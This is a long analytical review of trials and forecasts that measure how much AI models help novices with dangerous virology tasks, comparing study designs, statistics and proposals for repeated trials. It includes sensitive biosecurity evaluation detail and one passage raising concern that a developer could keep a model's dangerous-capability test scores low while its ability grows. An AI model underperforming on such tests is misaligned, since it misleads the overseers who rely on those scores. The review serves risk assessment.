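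The virologists' biggest mistake was expecting 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual rate. Perhaps the beginners they know are students with a supervisor, whereas Active Site's participants had nobody to teach them. The virologists were more accurate about the effect of AI. Their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, the closest in the table to the actual 0.8.

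Some of these forecasts were too high even allowing for chance. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate is about 2% to 13%, which excludes the overall median forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' 16%. The interval for the internet-only group, about 3% to 14%, excludes the virologists' 30% but includes the overall median forecast of 12%.

The forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points to the success rate, roughly doubling it. The trial's results make a 15-point increase unlikely but do not rule out a doubling. The institute's conclusion that the models were "less useful than expected" is therefore right about the number of extra people who succeeded, but not necessarily about the relative increase.

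When it planned the trial, Active Site overestimated both success rates by even more than the median forecaster did. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies.

### How the result changed estimates of risk

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The institute's summary says most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by its own count only 40% did. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 forecasters who had best predicted the trial's results, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

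These changes are small compared with how much the forecasters disagreed. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second round, which the institute takes as a sign of growing consensus. But the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's result, and people can move towards the group without learning anything about the risk.

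The institute also asked the forecasters to suppose that someone repeated the trial in 2026 and found more uplift. Their median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% for a result in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it succeeded. It rose to 1.3% for a result in which half of the participants succeeded.

A fivefold uplift in a real laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk in this survey, while a good score on a written test multiplied it by five in the earlier survey. The two surveys had different respondents, which may explain some of the gap. But a laboratory result is much closer to what an attacker would have to do, so it ought to raise the estimate more than a test score does.

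The second survey is also a rough check on the first. It began at least four months after SecureBio published o3's score. If the experts' earlier estimates were a good guide, a model that matched top virologists should have raised the perceived risk towards 1.5%. But the new respondents started at 0.3%, the same as the first group before anyone knew about o3. They were also estimating the risk of a slightly broader event, an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which should have made their estimates higher. Some of them may not have heard about o3's score, or may not have thought it mattered much.

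Nobody will be able to check the risk estimates themselves for a long time. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of a decade without such an outbreak is 97%, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without an outbreak would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

### Forecasting from tests and from trials

Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory, so they weren't simply too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI. We can't say that the same people made both mistakes, because the two surveys had different samples and each forecast can be checked against only one or two results. Someone who expected slow progress on the test might also have expected little uplift in the trial.

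The two errors came from different gaps in knowledge. A test score depends only on the model and its settings, so forecasters can extend the trend from earlier models' scores if those are available. In early 2025 the respondents had no published scores to extend. To predict a laboratory trial, they also had to estimate how many beginners would succeed without AI and how much of a model's ability the beginners with AI would manage to use. Knowing o3's test score would not have helped them estimate either, and it might have made their forecasts for the group with AI even higher.

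Zhang and colleagues later showed how large the second gap can be on written tests, where novices using models often scored lower than the models alone. Hong and colleagues suggest that tests can mislead partly because experts write the questions in technical language. In *2025 in Review*, a summary of SecureBio's AI work, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call it "an open question" how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. Donoughe helped write both the virology test and the first forecasting study.

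A forecast based on the trial has the opposite weakness, because the trial took account of the users and the laboratory but tested only the models of one summer. It gives forecasters one data point and no trend. After learning the result, most of them also lowered their expectations for future trials. That is reasonable if novices struggled mainly because laboratory work is hard, but much less reasonable if they struggled because the mid-2025 models gave bad advice that later models would not.

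### Forecasts for repeat trials

The institute asked the forecasters to imagine repeating Active Site's trial with newer models but the same tasks and number of participants. The forecasters knew the 2025 result, and their median predictions were that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% would in 2030.

| Year of repeat | Median forecast with AI | Middle half of forecasts | Expected successes among 77 people | People per group needed to tell it from 5.2% |
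|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7% | 6% to 7.5% | 5.4 | about 2,800 |
| 2030 | 11% | 8% to 15% | 8.5 | about 340 |

The last column uses the sample-size formula from the first section. A trial of the same size as Active Site's could not reliably distinguish either forecast from the 2025 result. If the true success rate rose to 7%, a repeat would still have four or fewer successes, as in 2025, more than a third of the time. At 11%, the repeat would probably have more than four, but the increase would be statistically significant only about one time in four.

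The forecasters agreed closely about 2026, with half of their forecasts between 6% and 7.5%. No result could confirm so narrow a range, because with 77 people only exactly five successes would give a rate within it, and that would happen less than one time in five even if the true rate were 7%.

The 2026 forecast may be too low. The forecasters made it months before the reanalysis of the trial's transcripts. If newer models did nothing more than stop people choosing the wrong DNA pieces, up to about eight of the 77, or 10%, might complete all three core tasks, close to what the forecasters expect for 2030. The institute notes that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected and wants to see whether laboratory results will do the same.

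In a repeat, the difference between the group with AI and the new internet-only group would also be hard to detect. If five people in the internet-only group succeeded again and the true success rate with AI was 11%, the group with AI would reach the 13 successes needed for a significant result only about 8% of the time. Even at a true rate of 15%, the 75th percentile of the forecasts for 2030, the group with AI would average between 11 and 12 successes, fewer than needed.

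## Whether the studies add up to a trend

Since January 2024, researchers have published about a dozen biology trials that compared people using a model with people who had only the internet. Sorting the trials by the age of the model doesn't show how fast uplift is growing, because researchers changed the tasks and the participants along with the models.

### The trials side by side

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported one of these trials in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. People without a scientific background wrote a laboratory protocol for producing a virus, and those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI did not name the models or say how many people took part.

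In the table, every comparison group had only the internet. Some of the ratios are simple divisions of the two published figures.

| Trial | Model (release) | Published | Age in months | Participants | Task | Internet only / with AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models | Jan 2024 | Unknown | 12 mixed teams of three | Attack plans | 3.52 / 3.30 out of 9 | 0.94 |
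| OpenAI | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | Jan 2024 | 10 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | Gains of 0.88 (biologists) and 0.25 (students) out of 10 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Aug 2024 | 3 | Experts and novices, number unpublished | Written answers | Novices: 20–30% / 50–70% | About 2 to 3 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 (May 2025) | May 2025 | 0 | 8–10 novices per group | Acquisition plans | 25% / 42%, 63% | 1.70, 2.53 |
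| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent (Jul 2025) | Jul 2025 | 0 | 33–48 novices per group | Two quizzes | 44.7% / 50.5%; 37.8% / 36.9% | 1.13, 0.98 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 3.7 (Feb 2025), Opus 4 (May 2025), Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Nov 2025 | 9, 6, 0 | Experts | Virus plans | 0.31 / 0.40; 0.27 / 0.50; 0.34 / 0.67 | 1.32, 1.82, 1.97 |
| Los Alamos pilot | o1 (Dec 2024) | Dec 2025 | 12 | 10 novices | Laboratory work | 2 of 5 / 3 of 5 | 1.5 |
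| AISI | Unnamed | Dec 2025 | Unknown | Novices, number unpublished | Written protocols | – | Odds ratio 4.7 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025), Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Feb 2026 | 3, 0 | 20 biologists | Workflow designs | – | About 2 |
| Hong and colleagues | o3, Opus 4, GPT-5 and others (to Aug 2025) | Feb 2026 | 6–10 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 6.6% / 5.2% | 0.79 (pooled estimate 1.42) |
| Zhang and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others (to May 2025) | Feb 2026 | 9–12 | 57 novices | Written questions | About 5% / over 17% | About 3.5 (odds ratio 4.16) |
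| Anthropic | Mythos Preview (Apr 2026) | Apr 2026 | 0 | 18 biologists | Virus plans | 0.37 / 0.64 | 1.73 |

How old a model is when its trial results are published depends mostly on who ran the trial. Since 2024, developers have usually published results for a new model on the day they announced it. Outside teams that named the models they tested published 6 to 12 months after the models' release. The trials most independent of developers therefore involve the oldest models at publication. The age of the models in two other outside results is unknown because RAND and AISI withheld the models' names.

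The last column mixes different quantities. Some figures are ratios of marks and others are ratios of success rates, and AISI published only an odds ratio. An odds ratio can't be converted into an uplift ratio without the internet-only success rate, which AISI did not give. If 5% of its internet-only group wrote a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 means that about 20% of the group with AI did, a ratio of 4. If 30% of the internet-only group succeeded, about 67% of the group with AI did, and the ratio is only 2.2.

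### How to estimate a pooled trend

The standard method for combining trials like these is a *meta-regression*, which fits a line through the results of many studies while allowing for differences in their design. For uplift, a reasonable version is

ln RRᵢ = α + β·tᵢ + γ·Lᵢ + δ·Eᵢ + uᵢ + εᵢ

- RRᵢ is the uplift ratio in study i. Taking its natural logarithm, ln, makes a doubling and a halving equal and opposite.
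- tᵢ is the release date of the tested model, in years after January 2024.
- Lᵢ is 1 for a wet-lab trial and 0 for an on-paper trial.
- Eᵢ is 1 if the participants were experts and 0 if they were novices.
- α is the log ratio you would expect for novices working on paper with a model released in January 2024.
- β is the trend. Each year multiplies the ratio by e^β, so β = 0.69 would mean that uplift doubles every year, and β = 0 that it stays the same.
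- γ and δ are the effects of laboratory work and of expertise on the log ratio.
- uᵢ is the part of the result that comes from everything else about the design, such as the time limit or the marking. Its variance, τ², is the *between-study variance*.
- εᵢ is the error from testing a limited number of people. Its variance is sᵢ².

Researchers can calculate sᵢ from a published 95% interval by taking the difference between the logarithms of its two ends and dividing by 3.92. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate has an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which gives an sᵢ of 0.32.

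Each study then has a weight of 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²). If τ is 0.4, roughly the spread of the log ratios in the table, the laboratory trial gets a weight of about 3.8. A trial with a million participants would have almost no sampling error, but its weight could not exceed 6.25, because it would still be only one example of how someone might design an uplift study. Adding trials therefore improves the estimate of β much more than enlarging them.

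### Two trials from the same months

Differences in study design can look like change over time, as the two largest sources of evidence on novices show. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift ratio of about 1.4 for a typical laboratory task. Zhang and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 4.16 for written questions, which corresponds to an uplift ratio of about 3.5. Participants in both trials used o3 and Gemini 2.5 models. In the written trial, the newest widely used model was o3, from April 2025, and in the laboratory trial it was Opus 4, from May 2025.

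The log ratios are 1.25 on paper and 0.35 in the laboratory, a gap of 0.90. An analyst who left out the term for laboratory work would have to attribute that gap to the one month between the models, and would conclude that uplift shrinks by a factor of about 50,000 a year.

Adding the laboratory term removes the absurdity but leaves nothing to estimate the trend with. Both trials used novices, so the expertise term is zero for both. Subtracting one equation from the other, and ignoring chance, gives

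β/12 + γ = −0.90

This is one equation with two unknowns, and any trend will satisfy it.

| Assumed trend | β | γ | Laboratory ratio as a share of the on-paper ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift halves every year | −0.69 | −0.84 | 43% |
| Uplift does not change | 0 | −0.90 | 41% |
| Uplift doubles every year | 0.69 | −0.96 | 38% |

All three rows fit the two results exactly. The only estimate they share is that laboratory work cuts the ratio to about two-fifths, and it barely depends on the trend.

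Other evidence also points to study design as a reason the results differ. Within the on-paper trial, people using the same set of models had an uplift ratio of about 5.4 on the Virology Capabilities Test but 0.9 on the long virology task, for which everyone had received the key paper. AISI's study had a similar design, with novices working on paper and an internet-only comparison group, and its result was also similar. Its odds ratio was 4.7, compared with 4.16 in the on-paper trial, and the intervals were nearly the same.

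*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia post about the two February trials, treats them as complementary because one measured physical work and the other measured knowledge and reasoning. It concludes that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The trials support the claim that AI helps more with the cognitive part, but they can't show how fast either kind of barrier is falling, because both tested models from the same spring.

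### Few studies, with date and design mixed up

The rest of the table is of limited help in identifying a trend. A regression can separate the effect of time from the effect of study design only if researchers have used each design with both old and new models. Only two trials took place in a laboratory, and their models date from December 2024 to August 2025. Every ratio for experts comes from Anthropic, and none is for a model older than February 2025. The oldest models, from 2023, appear only in a trial of mixed teams and in a trial that reported gains in marks.

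Medical researchers usually want at least ten studies for every explanatory term in a meta-regression. The equation above has three such terms, so by that standard it needs at least 30 studies. The table has 12 rows, and about half of them come from two companies. Only two rows report a 95% interval around a ratio for named models, and one of those ratios is an odds ratio.

Even with a perfectly balanced set of trials, researchers would need many studies to detect anything less than a very steep trend. If the studies were spread evenly over three years, τ were 0.4, and sampling error were negligible, they would need about 50 studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 20% a year in the uplift ratio. A handful would be enough to detect a yearly doubling.

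Anthropic's virus trials come closest to repeating one design on successive models. Their four uplift ratios were 1.32, 1.82, 1.97 and 1.73. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these ratios shows uplift growing by about 22% a year, but the 95% interval runs from uplift roughly halving each year to nearly tripling. Without the oldest model, Sonnet 3.7, the line shows uplift falling by about 5% a year. The fit also gives every round the same weight, although Anthropic changed the time limit and the internet-only scores drifted upwards.

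Because uplift ratios have a ceiling, a straight line is also a poor fit. Even if models kept improving, the ratio would flatten as it approached that ceiling (2.7 in the Mythos Preview round), and a forecaster might mistake the flattening for slower progress.

### The UK institute's series

Some of these problems disappear when one tester gives the same test to many models. AISI has done this with more than 30 systems since November 2023, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the results as its first public overview. The report covers models released from 2022 to October 2025 and came out that December, about two months after the newest of them.

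AISI's main biology test is a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions about designing experiments, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38%. The best model score rose from roughly 23% in 2022 to roughly 61% in 2025.

| AISI biology test | Experts' average | When a model first beat the experts | Best model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
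| Open-ended questions | 38% | Early 2024 | About 61% |
| Troubleshooting, in text | 44% | Mid-2024 | About 83% |
| Troubleshooting with images (three tasks) | 42%, 48%, 64% | Mid-2025 | – |

The models AISI tested overtook its experts on the open-ended questions at about the same time as the first model beat SecureBio's median virologist, in February 2024. Each organisation wrote its own questions and recruited its own experts, so the agreement is good evidence that models really improved then. Models took over a year longer to overtake experts on the tests involving images, which are closer to what a novice faces at the bench.

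AISI may not have asked the same questions throughout. It plots each test as one line against one expert average, which would make little sense if the questions had changed much, but it doesn't say that it kept them fixed. The questions are private, so outsiders can't check. Language models mark the answers, and switching to a different marking model could also shift the scores.

AISI's charts plot the best score so far, so their lines can never fall. AISI also dates each model by its first release, although it tested later versions of some models from before 2025. Those models probably look better than they were when they came out, and AISI notes that it may therefore underestimate the pace of improvement.

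Models' scores on AISI's tests will eventually reach a ceiling. The best model scores about 83% on troubleshooting, close to the 90% that some researchers count as saturation. Comparisons with experts have a ceiling too, because a perfect score on that test would be only 127% above the experts' average.

The report contains much less about people than about models. Apart from the protocol trial, AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between model use and success in growing cells. The two results are hard to compare because AISI published no numbers for the laboratory studies. AISI also gives a single human result for one unnamed set of models, which isn't enough to show a trend.

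AISI said it would publish regular editions, but no second edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) describes a new test of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology software from limited information. The test may matter for policy, since some developers withhold details of their tools to prevent misuse. But because the test is new, its scores can't extend any of the 2025 trend lines.

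SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a different series that does use a fixed set of questions. SecureBio regularly sends the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers and records how often they refuse. Between 6 October and 5 November most models barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. The series measures refusals, not the quality of the answers. The change in the Anthropic model still shows a weakness in the regression, because using the release date tᵢ is only valid if a model stays the same after it comes out. Two teams running identical trials with that model a month apart could have got different results.

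### The case for a trend

People who believe uplift is rising can point to benchmarks, expert judgement and human trials, which have all moved in that direction since 2024. The benchmark evidence is strong. SecureBio's tests, AISI's question sets and Epoch AI's general index all show large gains, and the tests RAND analysed show them on hard tasks as well as easy ones.

Official and company judgements have also changed. Peppin and colleagues quote a United States commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone making a biological weapon. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating its models as High in biology, and in September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could give significant help to people with basic training.

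The trials seem at first to fit this account. The RAND and OpenAI trials of January 2024 found no significant uplift, while the on-paper trials that AISI and Zhang and colleagues published from December 2025 onward found large, significant effects.

The three kinds of evidence are not independent, because developers base their judgements partly on benchmark scores. Counting both the judgements and the scores as support for a trend therefore counts the same scores twice. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak after they learned the laboratory result.

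The change from null to significant results is also weak evidence of a trend, because the January 2024 trials could have detected only fairly large effects. Among novices working on paper, the effect size was already a ratio between about 2 and 3 with GPT-4o in August 2024, and Anthropic's figure for Opus 4 nine months later was 2.53. These ratios could mean steady uplift, or growing uplift on harder tasks.

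Zhang and colleagues write that the pool of people with access to enough rare knowledge for misuse "is growing". Their trial shows that models gave novices a great deal of help in 2025, but it did not include an earlier model, so the growth is an inference from the benchmarks.

### The case that only test scores have a slope

Those who disagree accept that benchmark scores have risen but deny that anyone has measured a matching rise in what people can do. They argue that rising scores can be used to estimate uplift only if researchers know how much uplift comes with each additional point on the test. Nobody has measured that relationship, which would take several similar trials of models with different scores.

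The main evidence is Active Site's laboratory trial, which found no large effect of AI on novices on its most demanding measure. Active Site took this as "some confidence there was not a large effect". Many readers would have predicted a large effect, because by June 2025 models had beaten experts on both AISI's and SecureBio's virology-style questions.

The opposing view is a stronger objection to claims about how fast uplift is growing than to the claim that it is growing. The laboratory trial can't show that uplift stayed the same afterwards, just as the on-paper trial can't show that it grew. Growth is also plausible because the check of the laboratory transcripts found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had sent people in the wrong direction. A model that gives fewer wrong answers should help a novice at least a little more. Better advice would lead to worse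 results only if something unusual happened, such as models refusing much more often or users trusting them less.

The position that fits the evidence best is therefore that uplift has probably risen since 2025, by an amount that nobody has measured.

### What a forecaster could claim

From the test series, a forecaster could reasonably expect a 2027 model to beat the best 2025 model on AISI's biology questions, and could estimate the margin from the past rate of improvement, as long as scores are still far from the maximum. AISI warns against reading its report as a forecast, because real-world effects depend on factors that its tests leave out.

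According to AISI's report, the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete alone doubles about every eight months. This rate should not be used in a forecast for biology, for which AISI gives no doubling time.

Someone persuaded by the case for a trend could predict that novices using 2027 models will more likely than not benefit more than novices did in 2025 on the same tasks. The human trials do not support any specific rate of increase, such as 20% a year. A forecaster who wants a rate has to assume how benchmark gains translate into human success, and should state that assumption so that others can dispute it.

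Even if no trial has shown uplift to be rising, that does not justify a forecast of zero growth. A cautious forecast for a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models would start from the pooled ratio of 1.42 and its interval of 0.74 to 2.62, then raise the upper end based on a judgement of how much the models have improved. A forecast for a written test would start from 3.5.

The choice between those two figures can matter more than the trend. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a little-studied case in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment, which trained staff or robots in a remote laboratory then carry out. The novice would avoid most of the physical difficulties that held people back in the laboratory trial, so the on-paper result would be the better guide.

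## How trials could be repeated as models change

Nobody has measured how fast uplift is growing, because hardly any team has run the same trial on two generations of models. In his 2026 post for METR, Righetti proposes repeating trials on a schedule. Developers would keep running benchmarks on every new model. Between those tests, researchers would run large randomised trials, perhaps twice a year at first and more often later, to check whether the benchmarks had given a fair picture. If decision-makers needed evidence constantly, he also imagines a continuous trial, in which researchers would keep recruiting people and observe them as new models come out.

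Two trials a year would still leave the evidence fairly old. At Active Site's pace, a model released on the first day of a trial would be eight months old when the finding about it was published and 14 months old when the next finding replaced it. If the researchers could cut the grading, analysis and writing to two months, those ages would fall to four and ten months.

A continuous trial would always include the newest model, but it would collect evidence on each one slowly. Suppose a team enrolls 24 new people every month, divided equally between the internet only, an older model and the newest one. It would need almost ten months to reach Active Site's 77 people per group, and several newer models would have come out by then. Only a very large increase would show up sooner. By the sample-size formula from the first section, detecting a rise from 5% to 50% takes about 12 people per group,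 or six weeks of recruiting plus the time in the laboratory.

Medical researchers have run similar studies, called platform trials, which add and drop treatments while sharing one comparison group. They are wary of comparing patients on a new drug with patients who joined the trial before the drug was added, since ordinary care may have changed in between. An uplift team should be at least as wary, because the web that its internet-only group uses contains more and more AI-written help.

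Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a developer can reverse to some degree. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, and he thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Nobody can recall a model that users have downloaded. OpenAI and Anthropic already apply strong safeguards to their leading models as a precaution, so a trial would mainly help them decide whether to keep, strengthen or relax those safeguards.

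If a model's release can't be reversed, the trial has to come first, and there is little time to run one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an on-paper trial that the company ran before launching its model Beam. Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model, to plan how to reconstruct a virus, and graders looked for 14 things that a workable plan should contain. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a reasonable way to judge what a release would add, but the difference was not statistically significant and one participant was a large outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't show that without an internet-only group, because the two groups would also have scored about the same if both models had helped a great deal.

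### Money and staff

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark has the advantage that researchers can rerun it, but he thinks much of its value came from showing that models did worse than experts, and models usually overtake the experts within months. He argues that the costs of a trial and a benchmark per year of useful life are closer than you would expect.

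That argument applies better to LAB-Bench, which was largely saturated by mid-2025, than to the virology test, where scores were still rising in April 2026. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large enough trial costs millions. It suggests that researchers might be able to run such a trial every year, but not for every model generation.

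At the same cost per person, a trial with the nearly 640 people needed to detect a doubling of the success rate would cost almost $8 million. Righetti says most of the expense is fixed, so the real cost would be lower. He adds that giving recruited participants another model is straightforward. The software is easy to swap, but comparing two models requires a separate group for each, and splitting the same 77 people in two would weaken both comparisons.

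Righetti considers skilled staff, especially people good at running operations, scarcer than money. A team has to teach novices to use models that nobody has used before, and then search hundreds of pages of transcripts for bad advice. Righetti has an interest in saying this, because his post invites readers to apply for jobs at Active Site, but interviews by Paskov and colleagues support him. Ten of the 16 practitioners they interviewed had worked on only one uplift study, and Paskov and colleagues conclude that research teams keep reinventing each other's methods. Their interviewees suggested that several organisations contribute to a shared library of tasks, so that none has to pay for all the design work.

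### Keeping two rounds comparable

Anthropic's virus trials changed in so many ways between rounds that their ratios can't be compared directly. A team that planned from the start to repeat a trial could avoid most of these changes.

A repeat trial would keep the same tasks, time limits and materials. For Active Site's trial, that would mean keeping a main measure on which about one in 15 people succeeded without AI. A repeat could instead keep the tasks but use a more sensitive measure, such as how many people make a workable plan for assembling the DNA. It would need new DNA sequences of equal difficulty, because the correct answers are now public.

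Graders' standards can also change, which may be one reason Anthropic's score for Opus 4.5 changed between system cards. A team could check for this by mixing some of the previous round's plans in with the new ones, without telling the graders which were which. If the old plans got lower marks than before, the marking had become stricter.

The team should recruit new participants from the same places as before, under the same entry rules and for the same pay. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect how people perform. The team can't keep participants' experience with AI constant from year to year, but it can measure that experience before the trial and spread experienced users evenly across the groups, as some interviewees recommended.

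Each round also needs its own internet-only group. Anthropic's internet-only scores rose from round to round, so a team that reused its first comparison group would have credited the model with that rise.

### The older model as an extra group

A repeated trial would benefit most from adding a group that uses the previous round's model. For example, the team in the first section's invented trial, where 10% of people succeeded with only the internet and 20% with AI, could repeat it a year later with three groups.

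| Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 10% |
| First round's model | 20% | 28% |
| Newer model | – | 36% |

The success rate with AI has risen by 16 percentage points, from 20% to 36%. The older model hasn't changed, so the rise from 20% to 28% with that model must come from the users or their tools. More capable recruits are an unlikely explanation, because the internet-only rate hasn't changed either. The other eight points come from the newer model. Without the middle row, the team might have credited the newer model with all 16.

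If the internet-only rate had also risen, to 18%, both that group and the older model's group would have gained eight points, perhaps because search engines gave better answers or because the new recruits were more capable. It would then be unclear whether people had become better at using the model. The older model's uplift ratio would have fallen from 2 to about 1.6, although its lead over the internet-only group would still be ten points. The comparison between the older model's 28% and the newer model's 36% would remain fair, because participants were randomly assigned to a model and both groups worked in the same months.

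That comparison applies only to second-round users. Practised users may get more out of a new model than beginners would, and the team can't go back and give the newer model to first-round users.

The extra group is expensive if the models differ by only eight points. To detect a rise from 28% to 36% reliably, the team would need about 530 people per group, or almost 1,600 in all. With 77 per group, the margin of error on a measured eight-point gap would be about 15 points either way. The trial would need far fewer people if it used a measure on which the two models differ a lot. In Active Site's trial, 29 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials produced a workable plan for assembling the DNA. If a 2026 model raised that share to 90%, about 15 people per group who requested materials would be enough to detect the change.

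### Changing models, comparison groups and users

Paskov and colleagues asked 53 people for interviews in the summer of 2025 and spoke to 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. The interviewees described several problems that would be worse in a repeated trial than in a single one.

One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, found that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name had not changed, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If such a change reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the study measures a product that changed halfway through. Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. To include an extra group using an older model, a team would need that guarantee for a year or more. A downloadable model would be more reliable because the team could store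 its own copy and settings.

The comparison group also changes, so the ratio can stay the same while success rates rise in both groups. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Teams can guard against it by reporting both success rates along with the ratio. Using a fixed historical baseline is harder. Anthropic's old ASL-3 threshold used the tools of 2023 as its baseline, but nobody can recruit an internet-only group that has only the web of that year.

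Users also get better with practice. An interviewee from an AI company thought that a complete beginner might show little uplift at first but could succeed after six months of practice. Another distinguished between how well people use a model today and how well they will use it a few years after its launch. Repeating a trial with new beginners each time measures the first. To estimate the second, a team could add a group with months of experience using the model, which is slower but doesn't depend on a new release.

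Paskov and colleagues also relay a cheaper idea: studying people when a company gives a new product to some customers before others. This might work for office software, but it won't work for dangerous biology, because researchers can't watch customers attempt the task and would have to stop anyone they saw trying.

### Correlates of uplift

Vaccine researchers rarely repeat their largest trials for every new version of a vaccine. They look for a *correlate of protection*, an easily measured sign that predicts whether a vaccinated person will be protected. The amount of antibody in the blood is one example. Large trials establish the link by recording both antibody levels and who falls ill. Researchers can then judge an updated vaccine largely by the antibodies it produces.

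SecureBio proposes looking for a *correlate of uplift*, a score on a low-cost test that predicts the result of a human trial. The team running the trial would record in detail how people used the model, including where its advice failed them and where it helped them past a difficulty. Researchers would then find or write benchmark tasks that cover the same points and test two models on them. If the gap between the models' scores matched the gap in uplift between the groups that used them, the benchmark could stand in for the trial. Developers could run it on each new model, even before release.

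*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* closely observed ten people. A small, descriptive study like this can suggest which benchmark tasks matter, but showing that benchmark scores predict anything takes far more participants.

SecureBio writes that "a small number" of well-designed trials might anchor the cheaper tests, but gives no figure. A rough estimate is possible. Suppose the uplift ratio really does double as scores on some benchmark rise from 40% to 70%, and each 153-person trial measures the ratio about as precisely as Active Site's pooled estimate. For an 80% chance of detecting the link, researchers would need:

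| Plan | Trials | People in all |
|---|---|---|
| 153 people per trial, models spread evenly between 40% and 70% | 18 | about 2,750 |
| 153 people per trial, models only from the two ends | 7 | about 1,070 |
| Four times as many people per trial, one model from each end | 2 | about 1,220 |

At $1.9 million per trial, the first plan would cost about $34 million and the second about $13 million. The third plan has too few trials to show the shape of the trend, because a straight line fits any two points. Researchers would want at least one more trial in the middle of the range. The estimate also assumes that the trials are identical apart from the model. So "a small number" is realistic if the trials are large or compare models that are far apart. A trial that keeps an older model as an extra group gives researchers two points instead of one.

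Finding a real correlate is harder than finding a score that rises along with uplift. Righetti notes that scores on many benchmarks are highly correlated even across different subjects, so a few trials on successive models would probably show every benchmark predicting uplift about equally well. A benchmark could then stop predicting uplift when a developer trains a model on material that resembles it. SecureBio worries about the opposite case, in which a company keeps its model's score on a dangerous-capability test low while the underlying ability grows. Wrongly reassuring people would do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

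So far there is almost no data. Researchers could pair o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test with Active Site's pooled estimate, but that would give only one very uncertain data point.

### Replaying old conversations

Between trials, researchers can replay participants' old messages to newer models, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with Active Site's transcripts. A team could make this routine by choosing messages with a known right answer and testing every new model on them the day it is released. It would pay for computing and marking, but not for laboratory space or new participants.

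Participants' later messages are harder to replay because they depend on the old model's answers. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) suggests a solution, though its participants were playing a game with an AI coach. The researchers kept a real conversation fixed up to one message, reworded only that message, and compared the replies. They repeated this with four models from three companies. An uplift team could instead keep the participant's wording and change only the model.

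Each test would then end after one reply, before the conversation could stop making sense. But the newer model also receives the older model's errors as part of the conversation. Replaying a late message therefore tests whether the newer model would correct someone who had already gone wrong, while replaying a first message tests whether it would have led them wrong itself. A team should report the two results separately.

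When the game researchers had a language model play the participant for the whole conversation, the results differed from those of human conversations. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested using AI agents as extra participants in pilot runs, where they could cheaply expose a badly designed task. But simulated novices would be a poor guide to uplift, because the trial partly measures what real novices fail to ask.

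Replay may also be a better candidate correlate of uplift than expert-written questions, because it uses the participants' own messages, with all their vagueness and omissions. Testing this would take a new trial to see whether people with the newer model make the choices that the replay predicts.

### Who has committed to repeats

As of early December 2026, no organisation appears to have publicly committed money or staff to a regular series of comparable laboratory trials. Active Site comes closest. SecureBio reports that Active Site plans several follow-ups on other threat models and on problems with the first trial's methods. Both are good reasons for a new trial, but they mean changing the design, which would make it unclear how much of any difference in results came from the models.

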